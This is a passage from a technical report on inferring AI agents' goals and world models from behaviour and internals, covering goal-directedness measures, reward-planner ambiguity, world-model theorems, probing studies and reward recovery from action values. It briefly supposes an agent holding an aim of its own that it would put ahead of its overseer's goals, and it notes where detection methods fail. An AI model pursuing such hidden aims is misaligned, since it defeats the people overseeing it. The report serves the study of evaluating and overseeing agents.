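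By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies from reinforcement learning. A policy is frozen after training and generally won't adapt, so the agent is the training process. This is a reasonable account of where the goal-directedness came from, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has only the finished policy and wants to know what it will pursue.

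MacDermott and colleagues criticise *Discovering Agents* for leaving open what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MEG avoids this problem, but it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the agent meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring behaviour under interventions, as *Discovering Agents* does, might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

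They also concede that an interpretability method that could reverse-engineer a network might identify the right variables more robustly. They plan to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. That version would no longer be purely behavioural, and it would work best if the hidden states contained something like the variable the goal is about.

### Goals, bad planning and false beliefs

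All these methods must assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much the inferred goal depends on this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so the agent's policy is p(R). The observer sees only the policy and must infer both R and p.

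For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given. Suppose the grid agent walks straight to the exit. It may want to be at the exit and plan well, or want to stay away from the exit and plan as badly as possible. It may have a reward function that gives 1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for every other move, with a planner that looks only one step ahead. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that always produces these moves.

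Inverse reinforcement learning already had two well-known ambiguities, both milder than the one between goals and planning. First, adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Second, two different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in others. Watching more doesn't separate the agent's goals from its planning, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows the agent's complete policy.

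Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Any correct pair is enough to reconstruct the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in which the agent wants its own moves or wants nothing are about as simple as the policy, because a short program can build them from it. The explanation in which the agent plans badly and wants the opposite is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. These arguments assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly, but it is hard to see how a fair choice of language would reverse the conclusions.

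Observers therefore need what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. MEG makes one by considering only planners that are more or less noisy versions of an optimal one. Even so, it gives an agent that minimises U the same score as one that maximises U. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could make the minimiser's score negative, but the sign would then depend on assuming that agents try to do well.

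If an AI agent reaches the exit every time, it seems a small assumption that it is trying to get there. That assumption is much less helpful for explaining mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key that no longer opened anything, and behaviour alone doesn't show whether it had a weak second goal or a flaw in its planning. Looking inside the agent might settle the question. An engineer who read an agent's program could tell whether it minimises the length of a path or maximises the negative length, even though the two programs would behave identically.

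False beliefs cause a further problem. Suppose two agents both want to reach the exit, but one has learned that keys open doors and the other has learned that picking up any object opens doors. If the key is the only object in the training grids, they behave identically until someone puts them in a grid that also contains a ball. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs and use them to predict its behaviour in new environments. They derive bounds on that behaviour, assuming that a world model guides the agent. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on what anyone could predict from behavioural data alone, so a behavioural test may not reveal what an agent will do in a new environment, even if the agent is thoroughly goal-directed.

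### Reading a world model from either-or choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't be good at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals unless its policy contains an accurate model of its environment. Their method derives a world model from a policy and the goals it pursues. Planning, by contrast, derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model.

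Their agent is a goal-conditioned policy, so the observer can give it any goal and see which action it chooses. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or in the next step. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, which means that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable chance.

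Suppose the lock in the grid is faulty, so using the key opens the door only 70% of the time. The observer wants to learn this number from the agent, and gives it a goal with two branches. Both require the agent to try the lock ten times, but in one the lock must open at most r times, and in the other it must open more than r times. The agent has to commit to a branch with its first move, say left for "at most r" and right for "more than r".

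If r is 6, the first branch has a 35% chance of success and the second has a 65% chance, so a competent agent moves right. If r is 7, the first branch has a 62% chance, so it moves left. The observer repeats the question for each r from 0 to 10 and notes where the agent switches from right to left. It switches at 7, the median number of successes, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The agent's first moves are enough for this, so the observer never has to see anyone try the lock. Repeating the process for every combination of state, action and next state gives the full transition table.

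An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which limits the accuracy. If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 0.7, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if it keeps to a fixed failure rate on long enough goals. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of almost 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

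The theorem requires multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for goals about the next state may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Roughly, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Another assumption, that every state can be reached from every other, excludes many ordinary environments. In the original grid, for example, the agent never puts the key down, so it can't return to its starting state. The observer could ask about the faulty lock only if the agent could drop the key and the door locked itself again.

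Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience and recovered a transition table from each agent. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered tables still had a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error fell at about the rate the theorem would have predicted.

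### From worst cases to averages

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) explains why an agent that fails completely at some goals can still reveal a good world model. The theorem assumes a limit on the agent's average regret over a set of either-or goals, rather than on its regret for each goal. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable success rate, as a fraction of that rate. The theorem also allows the agent to choose at random between branches.

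The first step treats each goal as a bet. Suppose one branch succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the other with probability 1/2 − m, where m is the margin. If the agent picks the worse branch with probability w, its regret is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

With a margin of 0.25, the branches succeed 75% and 25% of the time, and the regret is two-thirds of w, the probability of picking the wrong branch. An agent with a regret of 0.02 on this bet can therefore pick the wrong branch at most 3% of the time. With a margin of 0.01, the same regret would allow it to pick the wrong branch 51% of the time, so regret is evidence of what the agent knows only when the branches' success rates aren't close.

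In the second step, the observer adds up the bets about one transition. For each threshold k from 0 to n, the observer records how likely the agent is to bet on "more than k successes". For a perfect agent, this likelihood is 1 for thresholds below the median and 0 for the rest, so the sum over all thresholds is the median. The observer then makes a small correction and divides by n to estimate the transition probability.

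Mistakes in this sum have two causes. Some thresholds lie so close to the median that the bets are nearly even, and the agent could answer those in any way. There are only about √n of them, so they matter less as n grows. On all other thresholds, the first step limits how often the agent can be wrong. If γ is the margin that separates the two groups, the average error over all transitions is at most

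√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + δ(1 + 2γ)/(4γ)

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In this formula, δ is the average regret. Take γ as 0.25, 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.02. The first term is 1.732/20, or about 0.087, the second is 0.03, and the total is about 0.117. The proof puts the remaining term at about 0.009.

This guarantee is weak. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Someone who guessed zero for every transition would therefore have an average error of 0.05, which is better than 0.117. Nayebi's full formula is tighter for rare transitions but still allows an error of about 0.07 here. With a regret of 0.002 and 40,000 attempts, the two terms add up to about 0.012, which would be informative. So the theorem gives an informative guarantee for large environments only if the agent is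 extremely competent at very long tasks. A real agent may know far more than the theorem can guarantee, as the experiment with 20 states suggests.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that much simpler goals can be enough. In the grid, the observer might offer the agent a choice between having the lock open on each of several tries and having it stay shut on a single try. An optimal agent prefers three openings in a row (a 34% chance) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four openings in a row (24%). From these two choices, the observer can infer that the lock opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

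### When the agent can't see the whole state

The results so far assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Cifuentes removes this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random, provided their regret is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two branches would always get at least half of the best success rate without knowing anything. Below the limit, the observer can recover the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent.

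Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive. He explains that the goals refer to the true states, including ones the agent can't distinguish, and that there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent can therefore wander at random until it happens to have made all the required attempts. Its only real decision is the first move, when it has to know which branch is more likely to succeed. It can even achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a time penalty might make the result false.

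Nayebi handles partial observation by testing what the agent can predict about its future observations. A test specifies a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. Suppose an agent stands at the locked door and can't see whether it is carrying the key, so it has to remember. If the key always works, the agent should bet that the door will open only if it has the key. An agent whose memory is the same with or without the key has to bet the same way in both cases, and it will lose half its bets on average. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes any two histories after which the agent should bet confidently in opposite ways.

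This doesn't yet reveal the probabilities, because a simple bet shows only whether a result is more likely than not. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same best bet on every test even though their probabilities differ. The observer can find the probabilities by letting the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying those odds until the agent switches.

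### How much one optimal policy reveals

These theorems apply only to agents that accept many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much an observer could learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for just one reward function. The environment has n states and m actions, and the observer initially treats all possible transition tables as equally likely. They prove that learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

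With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 100 × 2 = 200 bits. There are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that choose one action for each state. In almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰. The result holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, and for several ways of adding up reward over time.

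The policy's 200 bits are few compared with the 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 separate probabilities needed to specify the environment completely. An agent with one goal needs to know only which action is best in each state, so its policy reveals very little about how likely each result is.

The same proof shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, whichever reward function the agent maximises. An observer who sees only the policy and is completely uncertain about the environment therefore learns nothing about the goal. The observer has to know either the goal or the environment to learn about the other.

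### Knowledge without separate variables

None of these theorems requires a factored state. In Richens and colleagues' main result, each state is just a label, and the observer recovers a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. An agent that consisted only of a list of actions, one for every goal and history, would satisfy the theorem's conditions if the actions were good enough. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form an internal model must take.

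This is a very broad sense of "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the term has become surprisingly ambiguous and that one can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model. Competence does imply world knowledge in this sense, but the theorems don't show that an engineer could find any particular piece of that knowledge inside the agent, as retargeting would require.

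The observer, however, may well need factored states. In the twenty-variable world, a full transition table has about 1.1 trillion entries for each action, and the observer would have to offer the agent a series of bets for each entry. If the observer can describe the world with separate variables that mostly change independently, far fewer entries are enough, as with the office robot.

A recovered table can also leave out relations between parts of a state. Richens and colleagues consider a state made of two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same time step. For example, X might be a room's temperature and Y a thermometer's reading. Almost any transition table that fits this arrangement also fits one in which Y causes X. An agent can be optimal for every goal by planning with the table, so its competence doesn't show that it knows which variable is the cause. It would need to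 know this to cope with certain changes to the environment, such as someone holding a match to the thermometer. The table does show how the next state depends on the current one. If the labels specify whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open, the observer can calculate whether having the key now affects the door later.

Nayebi's "informational modularity" result sounds closer to factoring. It applies when the tests fall into separate blocks, such as tests about the key and tests about the agent's position. An agent with low average regret must then distinguish between the histories that matter for each block. With two equally common blocks, a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.02, the agent can confuse such histories in at most 12% of cases within either block.

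But the theorem treats the agent's memory as a single object and requires only that the memory distinguish the histories. A memory with one label for each combination of position and key would pass all the tests, even though no separate part of it represents the key.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither agent's memory makes distinctions that the tests don't require, then their memories must be equivalent, meaning that each can be translated into the other without losing anything. The memories can still have very different formats, because a lossless translation can turn a goal about one variable into a goal about two.

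The observer supplies the goals in these experiments, which is a more basic limitation for goal detection. Richens and colleagues' method shows what an agent knows when it is trying to do what the observer asked, but not what it would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, or whether it has an aim of its own that it would put ahead of the observer's. A grid agent that collected keys regardless of its instructions would have high regret on most tests, so the theorems would guarantee nothing about its knowledge.

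An observer could try to combine the two kinds of inference by recovering the agent's world model from its responses to supplied goals, then using that model to interpret what the agent does when left alone. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover the agent's own model, even a mistaken one, if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. The observer would still have to assume that the agent uses the same model in both situations, and assume something about how well it plans when pursuing its own goal.

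## The view that there may be no single goal or world model to find

An agent can cross the grid without planning a route. Suppose it follows three rules. If there is a key on the floor, it steps towards the key. If it holds the key and the door is shut, it steps towards the door. Otherwise, it steps towards the exit. Only the last rule involves the exit, yet the agent ends up there every time, and an observer would naturally say that it wants to reach the exit. Sceptics about goal detection suspect that many capable agents work like this, with no single goal for an engineer to find and no shared model of the world for a goal to refer to.

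### Behaviour without a central model

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes an early case for building machines this way. He divides an intelligent system into "activity producers" that run in parallel, each with its own link from perception to action. One might turn a robot away from obstacles, for example, while another moves it towards open space. They communicate very little with each other, and there is no central system to hold a map or a plan. Brooks reports that a series of mobile robots built on these principles ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

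He was criticising something close to what this report calls a factored state. In later remarks quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he describes how researchers in traditional AI came to assume that an agent needs an "objective model of the world with individuated entities" that it tracks over time. He adds that critics often read his earlier paper as rejecting representation altogether, a much stronger claim. The robots show that useful behaviour doesn't require such a model. But getting around an office is a narrow range of tasks, and the theorems on competence concern much more general agents, so the robots aren't a counterexample to them.

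Shard theory applies a similar idea to motivation. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "shards", or influences on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular contexts activate. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain credits the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and those thoughts gain more influence in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends this to artificial agents and aims to explain how training rewards shape the values those agents learn.

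On this account, a grid agent might have one shard activated by the sight of a key and another activated by an open door. That would explain why GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key that no longer opened anything. But the theory can explain any behaviour if a new shard can be added after every surprise, so it is informative only if it predicts from an agent's training which contexts will activate which shards.

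Proponents of shard theory are also less sceptical about world models than Brooks was. They generally expect shards to concern concepts in the agent's world model, such as the friend or the key. An engineer would then have to find several pointers instead of one, and each might still point to a variable. Some proponents also expect the shards that plan best to take control eventually, which could leave the agent with something close to a single goal.

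### How an inductive bias probe works

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that a network can predict well without a unified world model. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks. A learner given only a few examples of a new task has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to make certain kinds of guesses. Vafa and colleagues reason that if a network has learned how its world works, its guesses should be consistent with the state of that world.

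Their simplest test involves a walker on a line of five squares. The network sees only sequences of moves (left, right or stay), and the walker always starts on square 1. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. The experimenters give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network to predict the labels from 100 example sequences. They then record its predictions for other sequences. After repeating this with 100 different sets of labels, they calculate two scores:

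R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB is high if the network treats two routes to the same square alike, and D-IB is high if it treats different squares differently. Both scores matter, because a network that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB. On the published scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on this walker, and all five predicted legal moves every time before fine-tuning. The transformer still scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory as it reads a sequence, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores also fell as the line grew from two squares to five.

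This test does not depend on the format of the network's knowledge. Each state gets its own random label, so a network with a purely atomic code could score perfectly, and a high score would not be evidence of separate variables. A low score is therefore evidence against a unified world model of any kind.

### Accurate orbits and inconsistent forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet hadn't moved, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

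In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The experimenters fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of this state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

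F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The training data covered 9,000 systems, plus two observations from each of the 1,000 test systems. The masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It did this for five random samples of predictions, which the paper calls galaxies, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. When the experimenters replaced the network with a simple method that looked up the most similar known states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

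Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The comparison with the simple method shows that the data were good enough to recover the law, but the variety of formulas is weaker evidence because all five came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions were simply inaccurate, the search would fit the errors in each sample differently, even if the network applied one rule throughout.

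They also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 values. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't mention that the values were forces, so a model could fail even if it could apply Newton's law when told they were. All three models date from 2025, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

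### Whether the network lacked the variables or lost them

Two replies from 2026 explain the orbit result in different ways. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute it to the format of the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and initially given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions for two bodies, a network can't calculate the distance between them or the force that depends on it.

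Liu and colleagues tested what would improve this internal map, using simpler data about a point that swings back and forth on a line. The error followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. According to this formula, halving the number of bins cuts the error by about 60%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 55%. With 7,000 bins, however, the benefit of more data shrank markedly as the dataset grew, and longer codes for the bins hardly helped. Scaling up the original design would therefore be an inefficient way to fix the problem.

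They had more success when they gave networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained them on slightly noisy data, which stopped small errors from building up. Networks given a short history of the planet's positions developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. Those given a long history instead fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler might have done.

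A network that fails a test for one world model may still have another. The network that fits ellipses would fail a test for forces, even though it has a compact and coherent description of the orbit. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst has to specify a world model before their method can test for it.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and also trained a linear probe on the network, leaving the network unchanged. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, even on systems outside the range of the training data. With fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as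 mass. This matches the formulas Vafa and colleagues found, since three of the five contain only masses.

Fine-tuning doesn't always do this much damage. In a simulation of turbulent gas, Internò and colleagues recovered the total internal energy with a correlation of 0.81 after full fine-tuning, almost as high as the 0.83 from the best frozen network. Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error, making it look as if the original network had knowledge it lacked. In a simulated supernova, the original networks had failed to learn the dynamics, but fine-tuning still produced fairly accurate estimates of the energy, evidently by teaching the network something new.

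The two replies may be compatible, although they appear to conflict: according to one, the network never had an accurate map of positions, and according to the other, it had information about forces. Liu and colleagues measured the codes at the network's input, and later layers could have refined them. A probe can also succeed on information that the network never uses, so the frozen probe doesn't show that the network predicts orbits by calculating forces. The orbit experiment is still good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good performance on a related task, but it is no longer good evidence that the network had no variables for an engineer to find.

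### Othello boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8-by-8 board. They trained the networks on 20 million games, written as lists of moves without any depiction of the board. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

For the inductive bias probe, the experimenters used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, so a network couldn't score well just by recognising which moves had been played. The transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. By this measure, training on the game made the network worse at telling boards apart.

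The proposed explanation is that many different boards allow the same moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish them. To check this, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and pairs with different ones, where it scored 0.63. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong but still drew a board with the correct legal moves.

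If a network tracked only legal moves, its world model would lack what some goals refer to. For example, a player wins Othello by having more tiles at the end, and the list of legal moves doesn't reveal who has more. But another of the paper's experiments suggests that the networks tracked much more than legal moves. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more tiles, the transformer pretrained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Probes that read individual squares from Othello networks also suggest that these networks track the board.

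The paper reports a strong correlation between the inductive bias scores and performance on three tasks of this kind. It combines the scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and gives the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, five trained on Othello and five not, gives correlations with accuracy of about the same sizes (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96). But all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks.

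Much of this is due to one untrained network with a ratio of 22.8, when no other network reached 5. However, the correlations are also negative, between −0.6 and −0.7, among just the five networks that had trained on Othello. Five networks are too few to establish a trend, but these figures don't support the claim that networks with better scores make better use of the board. The finding about legal moves is more convincing because it comes from comparing scores within each network. When the networks learn a new task from very little data, they don't clearly distinguish boards that have the same legal moves, even though they have information about the board beyond which moves are legal.

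### When the goal determines the states

The Othello result suggests that a network's training task affects which distinctions it makes. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, claim more generally that an agent's goal determines what counts as a state. Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually choose how to describe states and then assign rewards to them. Amir and colleagues argue that people and animals have no such fixed description. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which vehicles are free.

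In their formal framework, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. An agent's policy, together with its environment, makes some experiences more likely than others, and a goal is a ranking of these probability distributions. If a goal ranks two distributions equally, they belong to the same "telic state". The full set of telic states for a goal g is

S_g = Δ(H) / ~g

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, ~g means "equally good according to g", and the slash means that the set divides into groups of equals. A telic state therefore describes whole courses of experience, unlike an ordinary state, which describes the situation at one moment.

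Their example is a walk to the park with six possible routes. If the walker only wants to reach the park, all six routes form one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee, the routes split into two telic states, depending on whether they pass the café. Similarly, in a grid without a door, an agent that wants to reach the exit needs to track whether it has the key only if its goal includes holding the key when it gets there.

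If agents work this way, an engineer can't first list the agent's variables and then look for the one its goal refers to, because a different goal would have produced a different list. Retargeting could fail for the same reason, since an agent that never cared about keys might have no variable for them that a new goal could refer to.

But the framework relies on knowledge that doesn't depend on the goal. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation after any history. They don't address how the agent learns this model. The walker has to know which routes pass the café before using a desire for coffee to divide them into two groups.

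Their example of a gambler with two levers shows the same dependence. The gambler's goal concerns only the expected number of wins. If each lever wins half the time, every strategy yields an expected five wins in ten pulls, so all strategies belong to one telic state and the description no longer distinguishes between the levers. But the gambler can safely ignore the choice of lever only after learning that the levers are equally good.

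So the argument shows that a goal selects which distinctions matter, but it doesn't rule out goal-neutral variables in the agent's underlying knowledge. Amir and colleagues describe their position as a middle ground between the usual view that the mind represents the world and views that reject such representations. Their claim is most plausible for an agent with one permanent goal, which could save memory by discarding distinctions that goal doesn't need. An agent whose goals change would have to keep distinctions that its current goal doesn't need.

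### Goals that nobody has listed

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of the detection methods. They argue that behavioural and mechanistic approaches both assume that goals are enumerable, meaning that an observer can list the candidates and define each one precisely enough to test. A probe for goals, for example, needs training examples labelled with the right goal. If the agent's real goal isn't on the list, neither approach will identify it, and no list is complete, because someone can always add another condition to a goal.

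Even a goal on the list may be impossible to test in some environments. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing a mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse that seeks the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. They also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to predict both grows exponentially with the number of decisions available.

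Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a system because different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and neither did a more complex, non-linear version. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

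This experiment is much weaker than their argument about lists. Goals are hard to detect in raw weights, partly because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a classifier would have to learn that they are all equivalent. Engineers usually train a probe on the activations of one network, where the order is fixed. The result is evidence against a universal detector that identifies goals from weights, but an engineer who wants to understand one agent doesn't need a universal detector.

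The argument about lists also has a partial answer. When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the best-fitting utility function, they had to specify only the variables it could depend on, not every candidate function. But an observer who leaves out the important variable will get a misleading substitute. Suppose an agent pursues keys that are always in the top-left corner, and the observer records only the agent's position. The best-fitting utility function will then assign high utility to being in that corner. The observer therefore has to list variables in advance more than goals, so detection depends heavily on the choice of description.

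Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task. They take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. An artificial agent might likewise track its progress without representing the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard propose placing AI agents in realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents want. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

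### What local rules leave for an observer to find

An agent made of local rules can still pursue an outcome reliably. The agent with three rules reaches the exit in every grid that has a key and a locked door, wherever they are. An observer who assumes the agent's goal is to reach the exit will correctly predict where it ends up. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the agent will get through the door, even though the agent stores no overall goal.

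The goal is less useful for predicting what the agent does along the way. If someone removed the door, the agent would still fetch the useless key, because its first rule doesn't depend on there being a door. An observer could predict this detour from the rules, but not from the supposed goal alone. If someone changed the lock so that keys no longer worked, the agent would walk to the door and stay there, even if there was another way round.

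Three rules are enough for one kind of task, but an agent with separate rules for every task would need more rules as its range of tasks grew. If the agent became general enough for the theorems on competence to apply, the world model they guarantee might still be spread across the rules.

Changing such an agent's goal is harder than predicting where it will end up. Suppose an engineer edits the last rule so that the agent steps towards a ball instead of the exit. The edit works if the ball is beyond the door, but if the ball is right next to the agent, the agent will still fetch the key and open the door before coming back for the ball.

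## Can a goal be read when it is stored together with world knowledge?

Many agents learn how good each action is in each situation and take the best one, without having a separate goal or a set of local rules. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. This value mixes the agent's goal with its knowledge of the world, because an action can be good for the reward it earns immediately or for the later rewards it makes possible.

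A small example shows how far an observer can pull the two apart. A corridor has five cells in a row, and the agent can move left or right. Moving left from cell 1 leaves it in cell 1. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, where the episode ends, and no other reward. With a discount of 0.9, the best achievable value is 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1. The agent stores eight action values:

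| Cell | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

No single entry represents the goal. Even pushing against the wall in cell 1 has a value of 0.656, because the agent can still walk to the exit afterwards.

### Subtracting the future

Each action value is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the best value of the next cell. An observer who knows where each action leads can therefore subtract the second part:

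r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next cell, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for moving right from cell 3 and 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0 for moving left from it. No move follows moving right from cell 4, so there is no later value to subtract and the reward is 1. The other five entries are all 0, so the observer has recovered the reward exactly.

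None of this needs a factored state. The observer has to know which cell follows which, but the cells could have arbitrary labels. If an action can have several results, the observer averages over them.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses the same formula in a proof about how sensitive policies are to changes in reward. The proof shows that the original table is the only optimal one for the reward the formula returns. It also shows that small errors in the action values cause only small errors in the recovered reward. If every action value is within 0.02 of the correct one, the recovered reward is off by at most 0.038.

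However, the formula returns a reward for any table, including one of random numbers. The corridor result is convincing because it is simple. Seven zeros and a one would be very unlikely if the table's numbers had nothing to do with reaching cell 5.

### What the observer has to know already

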